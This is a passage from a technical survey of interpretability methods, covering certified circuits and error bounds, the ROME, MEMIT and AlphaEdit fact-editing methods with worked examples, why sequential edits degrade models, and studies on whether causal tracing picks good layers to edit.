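Ordinary circuit search didn't produce a circuit that was both small and exact. The best quote-closing circuit, with 17 edges, got 511 of 512 new prompts right. Successive bracket circuits got 247 of 256 and then 255 of 256. A third got all 512 of its new prompts right, but only by keeping 340 edges and all 144 attention heads, so it hardly narrows down where the computation happens. Both tasks require finding the opening mark and copying its type, so the difference between their circuits probably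 comes from how this model learned them.

The quote-closing circuit was also too complicated for the solver, mainly because attention multiplies variables together. Somani therefore replaced two attention heads with short programs that select words by their identity and position. Retraining the whole model restored its behaviour, but it then no longer needed the programs. The original model already had a substitute for the two heads, since it made the right choice on 1,256 of 1,280 prompts with both switched off.

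In the next attempt, Somani trained only the weights that carry information into and out of the programs, and froze the rest. The trained weights contribute nothing when the programs are switched off, so the training could not create a new path around the programs. The final circuit has three edges, running from the token vectors to the first MLP layer, then to one program, then to the output. Somani verified all four properties on all 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds, with a smallest certified radius of 0.015. Each edge was necessary on 640 of the prompts.

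This proof is about a circuit that Somani built for the purpose, so it does not show that the original attention heads followed the programs, or that the original model contained any three-edge circuit for closing quotations. The modified model also still contains the older substitute, so the circuit does not fully explain even that model. The solver also found an error on a short input outside the list. As Somani acknowledges, running the circuit is enough to check its choices on 1,280 prompts, and the solver is more useful for claims about continuous disturbances.

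A solver can also disprove an explanation. In a separate experiment, Somani proposed a program to explain a quote-closing circuit derived from the sparse models of Gao and colleagues. The program matched the circuit on every example used to choose the program. The solver then found an input on which they disagreed, a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks. The circuit chose a single closing quotation mark, while the program chose a double one. A counterexample like this may be more useful for repairing a model than many more matching examples.

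### Certificates for copied blocks

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) covers larger language models, up to Llama-3.2-3B, which has about 3 billion weights. The method divides a transformer into blocks, each with one attention layer and one MLP layer. It writes a separate implementation of each block, runs it on recorded inputs, and measures how far its output is from the original block's. A certificate stores the measurements and digital fingerprints of the files, so anyone can repeat the check.

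A theorem then combines the errors of the separate blocks:

$$\lVert \hat F(x) - F(x) \rVert \;\le\; \sum_{i} \varepsilon_i \prod_{j>i} L_j$$

Here $F$ is the original stack of blocks and $\hat F$ is the extracted one. The number $\varepsilon_i$ is the largest error that block $i$ introduces, and $L_j$ is the largest factor by which block $j$ can magnify a difference in its input. If each of three blocks introduces an error of at most 0.01 and magnifies differences by a factor of at most 2, the first error can grow to 0.04 and the second to 0.02, while the third stays at 0.01, so the total error is at most 0.07. Andric proved the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

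For real models, the limit is far too high to be useful. In TinyLlama, which has 22 blocks and 1.1 billion weights, the calculated magnifications for five selected blocks ranged from about 160,000 to 600,000. With the lower figure, the limit on total error in the three-block example would be more than 250 million. The largest difference Andric measured in TinyLlama was about 2.13. The theorem also requires each $\varepsilon_i$ to hold for every possible input, but the measurements come from at most ten prompts, with 251 tokens in all. Andric describes the certificates as repeatable measurements, not proofs about unseen inputs.

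They also provide very little evidence about explanation, because each extracted block has the same design as the original and copies its weights. The only errors come from small numerical differences between the two implementations. As expected, the extracted TinyLlama predicted text almost exactly as well as the original. This result shows that the copy runs correctly, but the copied blocks are as hard to understand as the original ones.

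Andric also extended the certificates to edits. In TinyLlama, the edit multiplied the output of one MLP layer by 0.33. Refusals of 12 harmful requests, as counted by a keyword-based classifier, rose from zero to three, while the answers to 12 harmless requests stayed acceptable. Switching the layer off raised refusals to four but made the answer to one harmless request unacceptable. Similar edits to three blocks of Llama-3.2-3B had no effect on either group.

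The certificate for the TinyLlama edit records these counts and the size of the disturbance, which was about 4.3 at the site of the edit and up to 42.2 at the end of the model. Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026) object in *Certified Mechanistic Edits* that such distances measure how far the output moved but don't show how the edited model behaves. The unwanted behaviour can survive a large movement, and even a small movement can damage something else. They instead try to prove what an edited model will do.

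### Statistical guarantees

Researchers who can accept some uncertainty don't need a verifier, and two methods from 2026 work on an unmodified GPT-2 small.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* puts confidence limits on an average score, such as the share of the answer's lead that patching restores. An ordinary 95 percent confidence interval is valid only if the researcher decided in advance how many tests to run. If the researcher keeps checking the results and stops when they look good, the interval will miss the true value more than 5 percent of the time. The method uses wider intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks.

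For the task with John and Mary, 357 tests were enough to certify that restoring a 13-head circuit recovers at least 95 percent of the lead on average. A circuit with only three of those heads met the same standard after 840 tests. The certificate therefore can't be used to tell which circuit is the better explanation. An average can also hide failures, since a circuit that recovers everything on 95 percent of prompts and nothing on the rest would average 95 percent.

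The result also depends heavily on the chosen test. In a digit-recognition network, the study replaced the values of randomly chosen hidden units with their values from another image. A simplified version of the network, with half the units in one layer, agreed with the original 98.4 percent of the time when each unit had a 10 percent chance of replacement. With a 50 percent chance, agreement fell to 55.9 percent.

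Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address a different weakness, which is that a circuit can change when researchers use slightly different examples to find it. They delete examples at random, run the circuit search on those that remain, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component stays in the circuit only if the search picks it consistently enough. They can then guarantee, with 99.9 percent confidence, that it would stay in after any $r$ additions, deletions or replacements in the set of examples, where

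$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1.5 - \tau)}{\ln p} \right\rfloor$$

Here $\tau$ is the required share of runs and $p$ is the chance of deleting each example. With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p = 0.6$, the formula gives 1.17, which rounds down to one change. To allow five changes with the same $\tau$, each run would have to delete about 89 percent of the examples, so the set of examples must be large.

Dropping the unstable components made the circuits smaller. On the names task, the certified circuit had 58 percent fewer edges than the ordinary one and was equally accurate. But a stable circuit isn't necessarily faithful, since a search that returned the same wrong circuit every time would also pass. The guarantee also applies to one search method at a time, so it doesn't rule out the alternative circuits that Chen and colleagues found by changing what the search rewarded.

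Uddin and colleagues compare such certificates by what they cover and which inputs they apply to. The table below makes the same comparison and adds model size.

| Work | What it guarantees | Over which inputs | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadad and colleagues | The circuit's output stays within a tolerance of the model's | Continuous regions around a few images, or the activations they produce | Vision network with 72 filters |
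| Gross and colleagues | A minimum accuracy for the model | Every possible sequence | Transformer with one attention head |
| Somani | Four properties of a purpose-built circuit | 1,280 listed prompts, plus small changes to the final running sum | Modified model the size of GPT-2 small |
| Andric | Repeatable measurements of copied blocks, with an error bound that depends on unproved assumptions | At most ten recorded prompts for the copied blocks, and 24 for edits | All of TinyLlama (1.1 billion weights) and three blocks of Llama-3.2-3B |
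| Anani and colleagues | The same components stay in the circuit, with 99.9% confidence | Any set of examples within $r$ changes of the original | GPT-2 small |
| *Certified Interventional Fidelity* | Confidence limits on an average score | A stated population of inputs and interventions | GPT-2 small |

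## Rewriting a fact in the weights: ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit

Locate-then-edit methods can change a fact in a model's weights without a complete circuit for it, let alone a proof. They need only a layer and a position in the text, usually found by causal tracing, and a formula for changing the weights at that layer. Meng and colleagues introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to test what causal tracing had suggested about where GPT-2 XL stores facts, and most later methods are based on it. ROME writes one fact into one MLP layer. Its successors MEMIT and AlphaEdit write many facts and are designed to limit damage to other facts.

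### An MLP layer as a memory

An MLP layer has two weight matrices. The first, together with a nonlinear function, produces the list of neuron activations at a position, $k$. The second, $W$, has the neurons' fixed vectors as its columns, so the layer adds $m = Wk$ to the running sum. Meng and colleagues treat $W$ as a memory that stores the value $m$ under the key $k$, an idea from 1972 work on associative memories. When the model reaches the end of "Danielle Darrieux", the activations form a pattern that identifies her, and $W$ turns this pattern into a vector that carries facts about her. The key is the whole pattern, so someone editing a fact doesn't have to know what any single neuron means.

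One matrix can store several pairs. If one key is (1, 0) and another is (0, 1), the first column of $W$ is the value for the first key and the second column is the value for the second. The key (1, 1) then returns the sum of the two columns, so its value can't be chosen independently. In general, the number of keys whose values can be chosen freely is at most the number of coordinates in a key. Keys in Llama-3-8B have 14,336 coordinates, and a layer surely has to handle more distinct subjects than that, so its memory can only be approximate.

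The usual assumption is that training has made the total squared error as small as possible. If the columns of $K$ and $V$ are the stored keys and their values, then $W$ minimises $\lVert WK - V\rVert^2$, and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$WKK^{\top} = VK^{\top}$$

Nobody trained $W$ for this purpose, but the assumption makes the best change to $W$ easy to calculate.

### ROME in three steps

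The editor first finds the key for Darrieux. They have the model generate 50 random openings of 2 to 10 tokens, put her name after each, and record the activations in the chosen layer at the last token of the name. Because these activations vary with the text before the name, the editor averages them to get the key $k_*$.

Next, without changing the weights, the editor looks for a value that makes the model answer "English". The editor replaces the layer's output at the last token of the name with a trial vector $z$ and adjusts $z$ by gradient descent until "English" becomes likely after "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", again with random openings in front. A second term in the objective penalises any change in the model's predictions after "Danielle Darrieux is a", so that the model still identifies her as an actress. The resulting $z$ is the wanted value $v_*$.

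The last step is to change $W$ so that it returns $v_*$ for $k_*$ and disturbs the other stored pairs as little as possible. Write the new matrix as $W + \Delta$, and let $r = v_* - Wk_*$ be the gap between the wanted value and the current one. The change must satisfy $\Delta k_* = r$. The error on the stored pairs becomes

$$\lVert (W+\Delta)K - V\rVert^2 = \lVert WK - V\rVert^2 + 2\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Delta\,(KK^{\top}W^{\top} - KV^{\top})\big) + \lVert \Delta K\rVert^2$$

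The first term doesn't depend on $\Delta$, and the middle term is zero because $WKK^{\top} = VK^{\top}$. That leaves $\lVert \Delta K\rVert^2$, which equals $\mathrm{tr}(\Delta C \Delta^{\top})$ with $C = KK^{\top}$.

Each row of $\Delta$ is now a separate problem: minimise $\delta_i C \delta_i^{\top}$ subject to $\delta_i k_* = r_i$. With a Lagrange multiplier $\mu_i$, the minimum satisfies $C\delta_i^{\top} = \mu_i k_*$, so $\delta_i = \mu_i (C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$. Putting this into the constraint gives $\mu_i = r_i / (k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*)$, and stacking the rows gives ROME's formula:

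$$\Delta = \frac{r\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The change is rank-one, meaning it is a column multiplied by a row. In Llama-3-8B, such a change can alter all 59 million weights of the matrix, although it takes only 18,432 numbers to specify.

The matrix $C$ is the uncentred covariance of the keys, up to a constant factor. Nobody can list the keys that a layer stored during training, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from the activations on a sample of Wikipedia text. The size of the sample doesn't affect the scale of the edit, because any constant factor in $C$ cancels.

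### A worked example

A matrix with four weights is enough to show what the covariance does. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, and let

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix},\qquad k_* = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad v_* = \begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}$$

The stored keys make heavy use of the direction (1, 0) and less use of (0, 1), so call these the common key and the rare key. The current value for $k_*$ is (1, 1), so the gap $r$ is (0, 2). Then $C^{-1}k_* = (0.25,\, 1)$ and $k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_* = 1.25$, which gives

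$$\Delta = \frac{1}{1.25}\begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.25 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 0.4 & 1.6\end{pmatrix}$$

The new matrix maps (1, 1) to (1, 3), as required. The output for the common key moves by 0.4 and the output for the rare key by 1.6. Without the covariance weighting, both entries in the bottom row of the change would be 1, so both outputs would move by 1. If the bottom row of the change is $(a, b)$, ROME minimises the disturbance $4a^2 + b^2$, which is 3.2 for its own change and 5 for the unweighted one.

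ROME still has side effects, but it moves them to keys that appeared less often in the Wikipedia sample. This is a sensible choice if the sample resembles what users will ask about.

### One key for every question about Darrieux

In the sentence "Danielle Darrieux was born in", the model's activations at the name don't depend on the words that follow it. The key at the end of the name is therefore almost the same as the key whose value ROME changed, and $W$ returns the altered value. For the edit to affect only her language, later layers would have to use the language information in that value when the prompt asks about language and ignore it otherwise. The penalty on "Danielle Darrieux is a" only partly guards against the edit affecting other facts about her.

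*Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports this kind of leak. After an edit that moved the next Olympic Games from Tokyo to Los Angeles, models also named Los Angeles as the previous host. On one set of questions, nearly all of which kept the edited subject but asked about a different relation, GPT-J gave its original answer 37.4 percent of the time after ROME edits and 53.2 percent after MEMIT edits. CounterFact hardly tests for this, because its locality prompts change the subject.

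The edit can also fail to change answers that it should. The prompt "Name a native speaker of English" never produces Darrieux's key, so the change to $W$ has little effect. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ROME edits work in only one direction and that the reversed statement needs a second edit. The edit can also fail on a question about the lead actress in *The Earrings of Madame de…*, because the model may not identify her as Darrieux until after the edited layer.

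The original scores looked excellent. In tests of single edits on GPT-2 XL, the model rated the new answer as more likely than the old one on essentially every edited prompt and on 96.4 percent of rephrasings. The right answer remained more likely for 75.4 percent of neighbouring subjects, compared with 78.1 percent before editing. But comparing only two answers is a lenient test, and stricter tests have since given much lower scores. When Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model made up a career to match, crediting him with inventing the first vaccine.

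### MEMIT: many facts over several layers

An editor with 10,000 corrections could run ROME 10,000 times, but each run would disturb what the earlier ones had written. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* introduced MEMIT, which calculates one change for the whole list. Let $K_0$ and $M_0$ hold the old keys and values, and $K_1$ and $M_1$ the new ones. MEMIT minimises the squared error on both sets together:

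$$\lVert (W_0+\Delta)K_0 - M_0\rVert^2 + \lVert (W_0+\Delta)K_1 - M_1\rVert^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$(W_0+\Delta)(K_0K_0^{\top} + K_1K_1^{\top}) = M_0K_0^{\top} + M_1K_1^{\top}$$

The old weights already satisfy $W_0K_0K_0^{\top} = M_0K_0^{\top}$. Subtracting this and writing $R = M_1 - W_0K_1$ for the gaps leaves

$$\Delta = RK_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

In practice $C_0$ is the average of $kk^{\top}$ over sample text, multiplied by a number $\lambda$ that sets how much the old knowledge counts. A typical $\lambda$ is 15,000.

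*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out that ROME and MEMIT solve nearly the same problem. ROME requires the new value exactly, while MEMIT allows some error on the new facts in order to disturb the old ones less. In the four-weight example, with $C_0 = C$, MEMIT's change has the bottom row (0.22, 0.89), so the second coordinate of the edited output reaches 2.11 instead of 3. With $C_0$ a tenth as large, it reaches 2.85, and as $C_0$ shrinks towards zero, the result approaches ROME's.

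MEMIT also spreads the edit across several layers, because smaller changes to each matrix tend to do less harm. In GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8, the range that causal tracing picked out. The editor first uses gradient descent to find a running sum for the end of the name at layer 8 that would make the model answer "English". The six layers must together close the gap between this target and the current running sum. The editor assigns a sixth of the gap to layer 3, applies the formula there, runs the model again, measures the remaining gap, and assigns a fifth of it to layer 4. Layer 5 gets a quarter of the next remainder, and so on until layer 8 gets all that is left.

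If the gap is 6 units and every layer supplies its full share, each supplies 1. If layer 3 supplies only 0.5, then 5.5 units remain and layer 4 has to supply 1.1. The procedure corrects for shortfalls, but it also makes each layer's edit depend on earlier edits, which is a problem for the exact theory described below.

In the original test, MEMIT wrote 10,000 CounterFact edits into GPT-J in one batch. The new answer was then more probable than the old one on 98.9 percent of edited prompts. The right answer remained more probable on 73.7 percent of neighbouring prompts, down from 83.5 percent before the edits. ROME, applied to the same facts one after another, began to deteriorate by 32 edits and ended at 50.2 percent, which is no better than chance in a test that compares two answers.

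### AlphaEdit: staying out of the way

MEMIT trades some damage to old facts for success on new ones, however large $\lambda$ is. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this trade-off in *AlphaEdit* by allowing only changes $\Delta$ for which $\Delta K_0 = 0$, where $K_0$ contains the preserved keys. Then $(W+\Delta)K_0 = WK_0$, so the layer's output for each of those keys stays exactly the same.

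To find such changes, they collected keys from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia. The matrix $K_0$ then has 100,000 columns, so they worked with the much smaller $K_0K_0^{\top}$. Both matrices rule out the same directions, because if $K_0K_0^{\top}x = 0$ then $x^{\top}K_0K_0^{\top}x = \lVert K_0^{\top}x\rVert^2 = 0$, so $x$ is at right angles to every preserved key. The eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^{\top}$ with eigenvalue zero span all these unused directions. If $\hat U$ has those eigenvectors as its columns, the projection $P = \hat U\hat U^{\top}$ keeps the part of a vector that lies in unused directions and deletes the rest. AlphaEdit then looks for a change of the form $\Delta P$ that minimises

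$$\lVert (W+\Delta P)K_1 - V_1\rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P\rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P K_p\rVert^2$$

The first term fits the new facts, and the second keeps the change small. In the third, $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits, which the editor also wants to leave alone. Setting the derivative to zero and collecting the terms in $\Delta P$ gives, with $R = V_1 - WK_1$,

$$\Delta P = RK_1^{\top}P\,\big(K_pK_p^{\top}P + K_1K_1^{\top}P + I\big)^{-1}$$

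In the four-weight example, protecting the common key means projecting out (1, 0). Only the second coordinate of the edited key remains, so it has to produce the whole change of 2. Leaving out the size penalty, the result is

$$\Delta P = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

| Rule | Bottom row of the change | Common key moves by | Rare key moves by | Second coordinate of the edited output (target 3) |
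|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| ROME | (0.4, 1.6) | 0.4 | 1.6 | 3 |
| MEMIT, one edit | (0.22, 0.89) | 0.22 | 0.89 | 2.11 |
| AlphaEdit, no size penalty | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The output for the common key doesn't change, so all the disturbance falls on the rare key. By ROME's measure the total is 4, compared with 3.2 for ROME's own edit. The disturbance also rises steeply when the edited key lies mostly in protected directions. If the key were (1, 0.1), its second coordinate would still have to produce the change of 2, so the bottom row would be (0, 20) and the output for the rare key would change by 20. The size penalty prevents such extremes by letting the edit fall short of the full change.

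Strictly, this example has no unused direction, because the rare key has eigenvalue 1. Real models have the same problem, since their eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero. Fang and colleagues treat any eigenvalue up to 0.01 as zero, so the protection is approximate even for the 100,000 sampled facts and is not guaranteed for facts outside the sample.

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts all three methods into one formula, which weights the error on new facts by $\lambda_1$ and the error on old facts by $\lambda_2$. MEMIT uses finite weights. Letting $\lambda_1$ grow without limit gives ROME, which requires the new value to be matched exactly, and letting $\lambda_2$ grow without limit gives a rule like AlphaEdit's.

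Fang and colleagues published scores for 2,000 edits made in batches of 100. On Llama-3-8B, the new answer was more probable than the old one on 98.9 percent of edited prompts with AlphaEdit, compared with 65.7 percent with MEMIT. Suresh and Hariharan (2026) reran the released code in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* and got 99.3 percent. But in their run, the share of neighbouring prompts on which the right answer remained more probable fell from 89.5 to 69.0 percent, close to the original result. A perfect guarantee on the right set of keys would have prevented this drop, so either the sample missed much of what those answers depend on or the small eigenvalues matter.

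The edited models also wrote incoherent text, and Suresh and Hariharan couldn't establish whether the method or the code caused this. AlphaEdit mostly failed on Gemma 2. They suspect the cause is a step in that model that rescales the MLP output before adding it to the running sum, because the formula assumes the output is added unchanged.

### Why sequential edits ruin a model

Developers discover errors over months, so they would like to correct each one as it comes up. Such sequential editing has worked poorly. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied MEMIT to GPT-J one fact at a time. Scores on neighbouring facts fell steadily over 2,000 edits, although the model lost almost three times as many earlier edits with ROME as with MEMIT.

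Liu and colleagues compared making one edit per step with batch editing, which fits all the facts in one calculation, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With one edit per step, MEMIT and AlphaEdit had both failed after about 2,000 edits. The new answers no longer appeared, and the model could no longer judge whether a film review was positive. Batch editing still worked at 10,000 edits. This doesn't contradict AlphaEdit's original scores, which came from 2,000 edits in batches of 100 and so changed the weights only 20 times. But even with batches, Suresh and Hariharan found that AlphaEdit's success rate on Llama-3-8B had fallen to 49 percent by 5,000 edits. On GPT-J, the rate fell just as far and then recovered to 98 percent at 10,000 edits, which they could not explain.

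Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to growth in the weights, and they sort sequential methods by how they treat past edits. A *history-agnostic* method, such as MEMIT run repeatedly, protects the original keys but takes no account of earlier edits. For edit $t$, with key $k_t$ and gap $r_t$, it adds

$$r_tk_t^{\top}\,\big(k_tk_t^{\top} + K_0K_0^{\top}\big)^{-1}$$

A *history-regularised* method, such as AlphaEdit, also includes the keys of all earlier edits in the inverse, which makes each new change smaller. After each edit, a *batch-equivalent* method produces the same weights as a single batch calculation would have.

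Suppose that no key is longer than $C_k$ and no gap longer than $C_r$, that $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $K_0K_0^{\top}$, and that the keys cover every direction to at least some degree $\alpha$. Then the size of the weights after $t$ edits can exceed its original value by at most

$$\frac{C_r}{2\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}}\,t, \qquad \frac{C_rC_k}{\alpha}\,(1+\log t), \qquad \frac{C_rC_k}{\alpha}$$

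for the history-agnostic, history-regularised and batch-equivalent methods respectively. The linear bound arises because a history-agnostic edit can be as large at step 10,000 as at step 1, and in the worst case every edit pushes the same way. In a history-regularised method, the matrix inside the inverse grows with each edit, so edit $t$ is at most about $1/t$ as large as the first, and $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1t$ grows like $\log t$. In a batch calculation, the terms for the new facts can grow in proportion to $t$, but the inverse shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, and the two cancel.

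Liu and colleagues use a memory with a single weight to show that all three rates can occur. When $K_0K_0^{\top}$, every key and every gap equal 1, the history-agnostic rule adds $1/2$ at each step, the history-regularised rule adds $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$, and the batch solution is $t/(t+1)$ in total.

| Edits | History-agnostic | History-regularised | Batch-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
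| 100 | 50 | 4.2 | 0.99 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 7.2 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 8.8 | 1.00 |

All these edits concern the same key, and a total change of 1 is enough to close the gap measured from the original weight. The rule that doesn't account for earlier edits overshoots this total 5,000-fold.

In the experiments, the methods ranked in the same order for weight growth. History-agnostic methods usually broke down within a few hundred edits, and history-regularised ones after several thousand. With the history-regularised version of MEMIT, the weights grew very rapidly at around 6,000 edits, just as the scores collapsed.

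However, logarithmic growth is too slow to explain an explosion. In the table, the history-regularised weight grows by less than a quarter between 2,000 and 10,000 edits. Liu and colleagues reply that $C_k$ and $C_r$ are not really constant near a collapse, since keys and gaps can grow with the weights. That seems right, but it means the bounds stop applying near a collapse, when an editor most needs them. The more likely explanation is a feedback loop in which larger weights produce larger gaps, and larger gaps lead to larger edits. The theory explains which methods enter the loop sooner. Its assumption that keys cover every direction also fits poorly with AlphaEdit, which depends on directions that preserved keys hardly use.

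Some editing methods instead trim each change after calculating it, for instance by setting its smallest entries to zero. Liu and colleagues proved that trimming does not change the underlying method's growth rate. In their tests, trimming delayed the collapse by at most a few hundred edits.

### Making sequential edits match a batch

An editor who wants the batch result after every edit could keep all the old keys and gaps and redo the whole calculation each time. Liu and colleagues show that two running totals are enough:

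$$A_j = \lambda_1\sum_{i\le j}k_ik_i^{\top} + \lambda_2K_0K_0^{\top}, \qquad B_j = \lambda_1\sum_{i\le j}r_ik_i^{\top}$$

The batch solution for the first $j$ edits is $\Delta_j = B_jA_j^{-1}$, so $B_j = \Delta_jA_j$. When a new edit arrives with key $k$ and gap $r$, the totals become $A_{j+1} = A_j + \lambda_1kk^{\top}$ and $B_{j+1} = B_j + \lambda_1rk^{\top}$. Therefore

$$\Delta_{j+1}A_{j+1} = \Delta_jA_j + \lambda_1rk^{\top} = \Delta_jA_{j+1} + \lambda_1(r - \Delta_jk)k^{\top}$$

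and multiplying by the inverse of $A_{j+1}$ gives the update:

$$\Delta_{j+1} = \Delta_j + \lambda_1\,(r - \Delta_jk)\,k^{\top}A_{j+1}^{-1}$$

The history-regularised rule is the same except that it has $r$ where this one has $r - \Delta_jk$. The extra term is the change that earlier edits have already made to the output for the new key. If they have moved it by 0.9 of the required 1, this update adds only the remaining 0.1, while the history-regularised rule starts with the full 1. This requires an editor to keep a copy of the original weights and measure every gap from them. Engineers have long used the same algebra, called recursive least squares, to update an estimate as new measurements arrive.

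The storage doesn't grow with the number of edits. For one layer of Llama-3-8B it is about 1 gigabyte, most of which the older methods also need. The fastest version, which also updates the inverse step by step, made 10,000 edits in 9 hours, compared with 16 for MEMIT and 18 for AlphaEdit. But it accumulates rounding errors. With this version, Qwen3-8B gave the new answer for 81.2 percent of 10,000 edited prompts, compared with 91.3 percent for a true batch edit. Recalculating the weights from the two totals at every step matched the batch edit exactly but eliminated the speed advantage.

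The equivalence also holds only if each layer's keys and gaps stay fixed. They change in MEMIT's own procedure, because editing layer 3 alters the keys that reach layer 4. Liu and colleagues therefore edited the layers independently in their main experiments. When they restored the dependence between layers, success on Qwen3-8B was 89.7 percent with targets calculated from the original model and 93.8 percent with targets recalculated after each edit. The batch version scored 92.1 percent, so losing exact equivalence did little harm.

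Qwen3-8B still worked after 10,000 batch-equivalent edits. Between 1,000 and 10,000 edits, its accuracy fell from 83.0 to 81.5 percent on the film reviews and from 72.5 to 70.5 percent on a broad test of knowledge. Over the same range, the weights of four of the five edited layers hardly grew, while those of the earliest layer grew by a quarter and were still growing slowly at the end.

The edited model did much worse on rephrased questions. Under a strict test, which requires the new answer to be the model's top prediction, it got 49.0 percent of CounterFact's rephrasings right after 10,000 edits. It got 54.4 percent right after 1,000 edits, so most of the failures had little to do with the number of edits.

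## Whether knowing the location helps the repair

Locate-then-edit methods assume that the best place to change a fact is where causal tracing finds it. ROME and MEMIT seemed to support this, since tracing pointed to early and middle MLP layers and edits there worked. But both methods use layers chosen from averages over many facts. If the assumption is right, it should also hold for single facts. For example, if the strongest trace for the fact about Darrieux is at layer 18, an edit there should work better than one at layer 6.

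### Testing the assumption fact by fact

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. They traced each fact through the model's 28 MLP layers, restoring five layers at a time, and recorded what share of the lost probability came back. They then used ROME to make the same edit at each of nine layers, one layer at a time. Their measure of edit success was the share of the possible gain that the edit achieved:

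$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{English}) - P_{\text{before}}(\text{English})}{1 - P_{\text{before}}(\text{English})}$$

If an edit raises "English" from 0.02 to 0.90, the score is 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90.

At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the trace and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Many facts had their strongest traces well away from the layers that MEMIT edits, for example in layers 16 to 20, but edits to MEMIT's usual layers still changed them.

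Hase and colleagues also found that the layer ROME edited, alone, predicted 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success. Adding the trace raised this to 94.8 percent.

These numbers somewhat exaggerate the contrast. ROME scored above 96 percent on average at every tested layer except the last, layer 28, so there was little variation for a trace to predict. Much of the layer's predictive power probably comes from the failures at layer 28. Rephrased questions are a better test because their scores vary more. For these, the layer alone predicted 27.9 percent of the variation, and the trace added 2.4 percentage points. This addition doesn't mean that stronger traces marked better places to edit, because the trace had a slightly negative correlation at most layers with the average score across the edited question, its rephrasings and neighbouring subjects.

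The result was much the same in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and when the researchers located facts by setting activations to zero. It also held for the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, even though a trace should have been most useful for these facts.

### Making the edit more like the trace

Replacing "French" with "English" differs from causal tracing, which measures how "French" returns after noise has removed it. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other tasks:

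- *Tracing reversal* trains the model to give whatever answer it gave when noise covered the name.
- *Fact erasure* lowers the probability of "French" without specifying a replacement.
- *Fact amplification* raises the probability of "French" further.
- *Fact forcing* adds noise to the name and trains the model to answer "French" anyway.

They tried each task with ROME, MEMIT and two versions of fine-tuning, which changes weights by further training. One version changed a single layer, and the other changed five adjacent layers, the number that tracing restored together.

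The trace helped most with fact forcing by fine-tuning. It raised the share of variation that could be predicted by 2.7 percentage points when the researchers trained one layer and by 3.2 when they trained five. Some relationship is unsurprising, because fact forcing uses the same noisy input as the trace and aims for the same answer. But nobody needs to repair a model this way. Erasure is a much more realistic task, and there the trace added at most 0.3 points.

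### Why edits work in the wrong layer

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override the contributions of other layers. Suppose that layers 16 to 20 together put "French" 4 points ahead of "English" (the numbers here are invented). If an edit at layer 6 adds 9 points to "English", the model will answer "English" by 5 points, even though the later layers still add more to "French". ROME adjusts its new value until the answer changes, so it can make the edit's contribution as large as necessary.

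This also explains how tracing can suggest a good default layer while giving little help with a particular fact. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, used a variant of ROME to edit each fact at every layer of three models. Most facts in a dataset had the same best layer. The table shows how often GPT-2 XL gave the new answer when they chose the layer in different ways:

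| How they chose the layer | CounterFact | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer for each fact, by trial | 100% | 89.0% |
| Best single layer for all facts, by trial | 98.7% | 82.6% |
| Gradients for the old and new answers | 95.9% | 74.8% |
| Causal tracing | 94.2% | 68.9% |

The gradient method selects the layer where the weight changes that would affect the old answer most resemble those that would affect the new one. Datta and colleagues report that layers chosen by tracing beat random layers, but an editor can choose a better layer by making trial edits on other facts. The gradient method was 30 to 60 times faster than trying every layer, while tracing sometimes took nearly as long as trying them all.

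Even on average, the relationship between tracing and edit success varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that generate text by filling in hidden words. The correlation between tracing and edit success across layers was 0.98 in one and 0.33 in the other. In the second model, three ways of locating facts agreed, but edits also worked well in many layers that all three ranked low. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that in models that process speech, layers with stronger traces generally gave better edits.

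A trace for one fact can also depend on the wording of the prompt. With *KnowledgeDebugger*, the strongest trace for the location of the Eiffel Tower was at layer 16 for one sentence, layer 12 for another and layer 20 for a third. An editor who wants one weight change to work for all three sentences can't make it at all three layers.

### Editing random attention heads

If the override explanation is right, edits might work in many places, including ones that no method would pick out. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this by editing for truthfulness instead of a single fact. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions.

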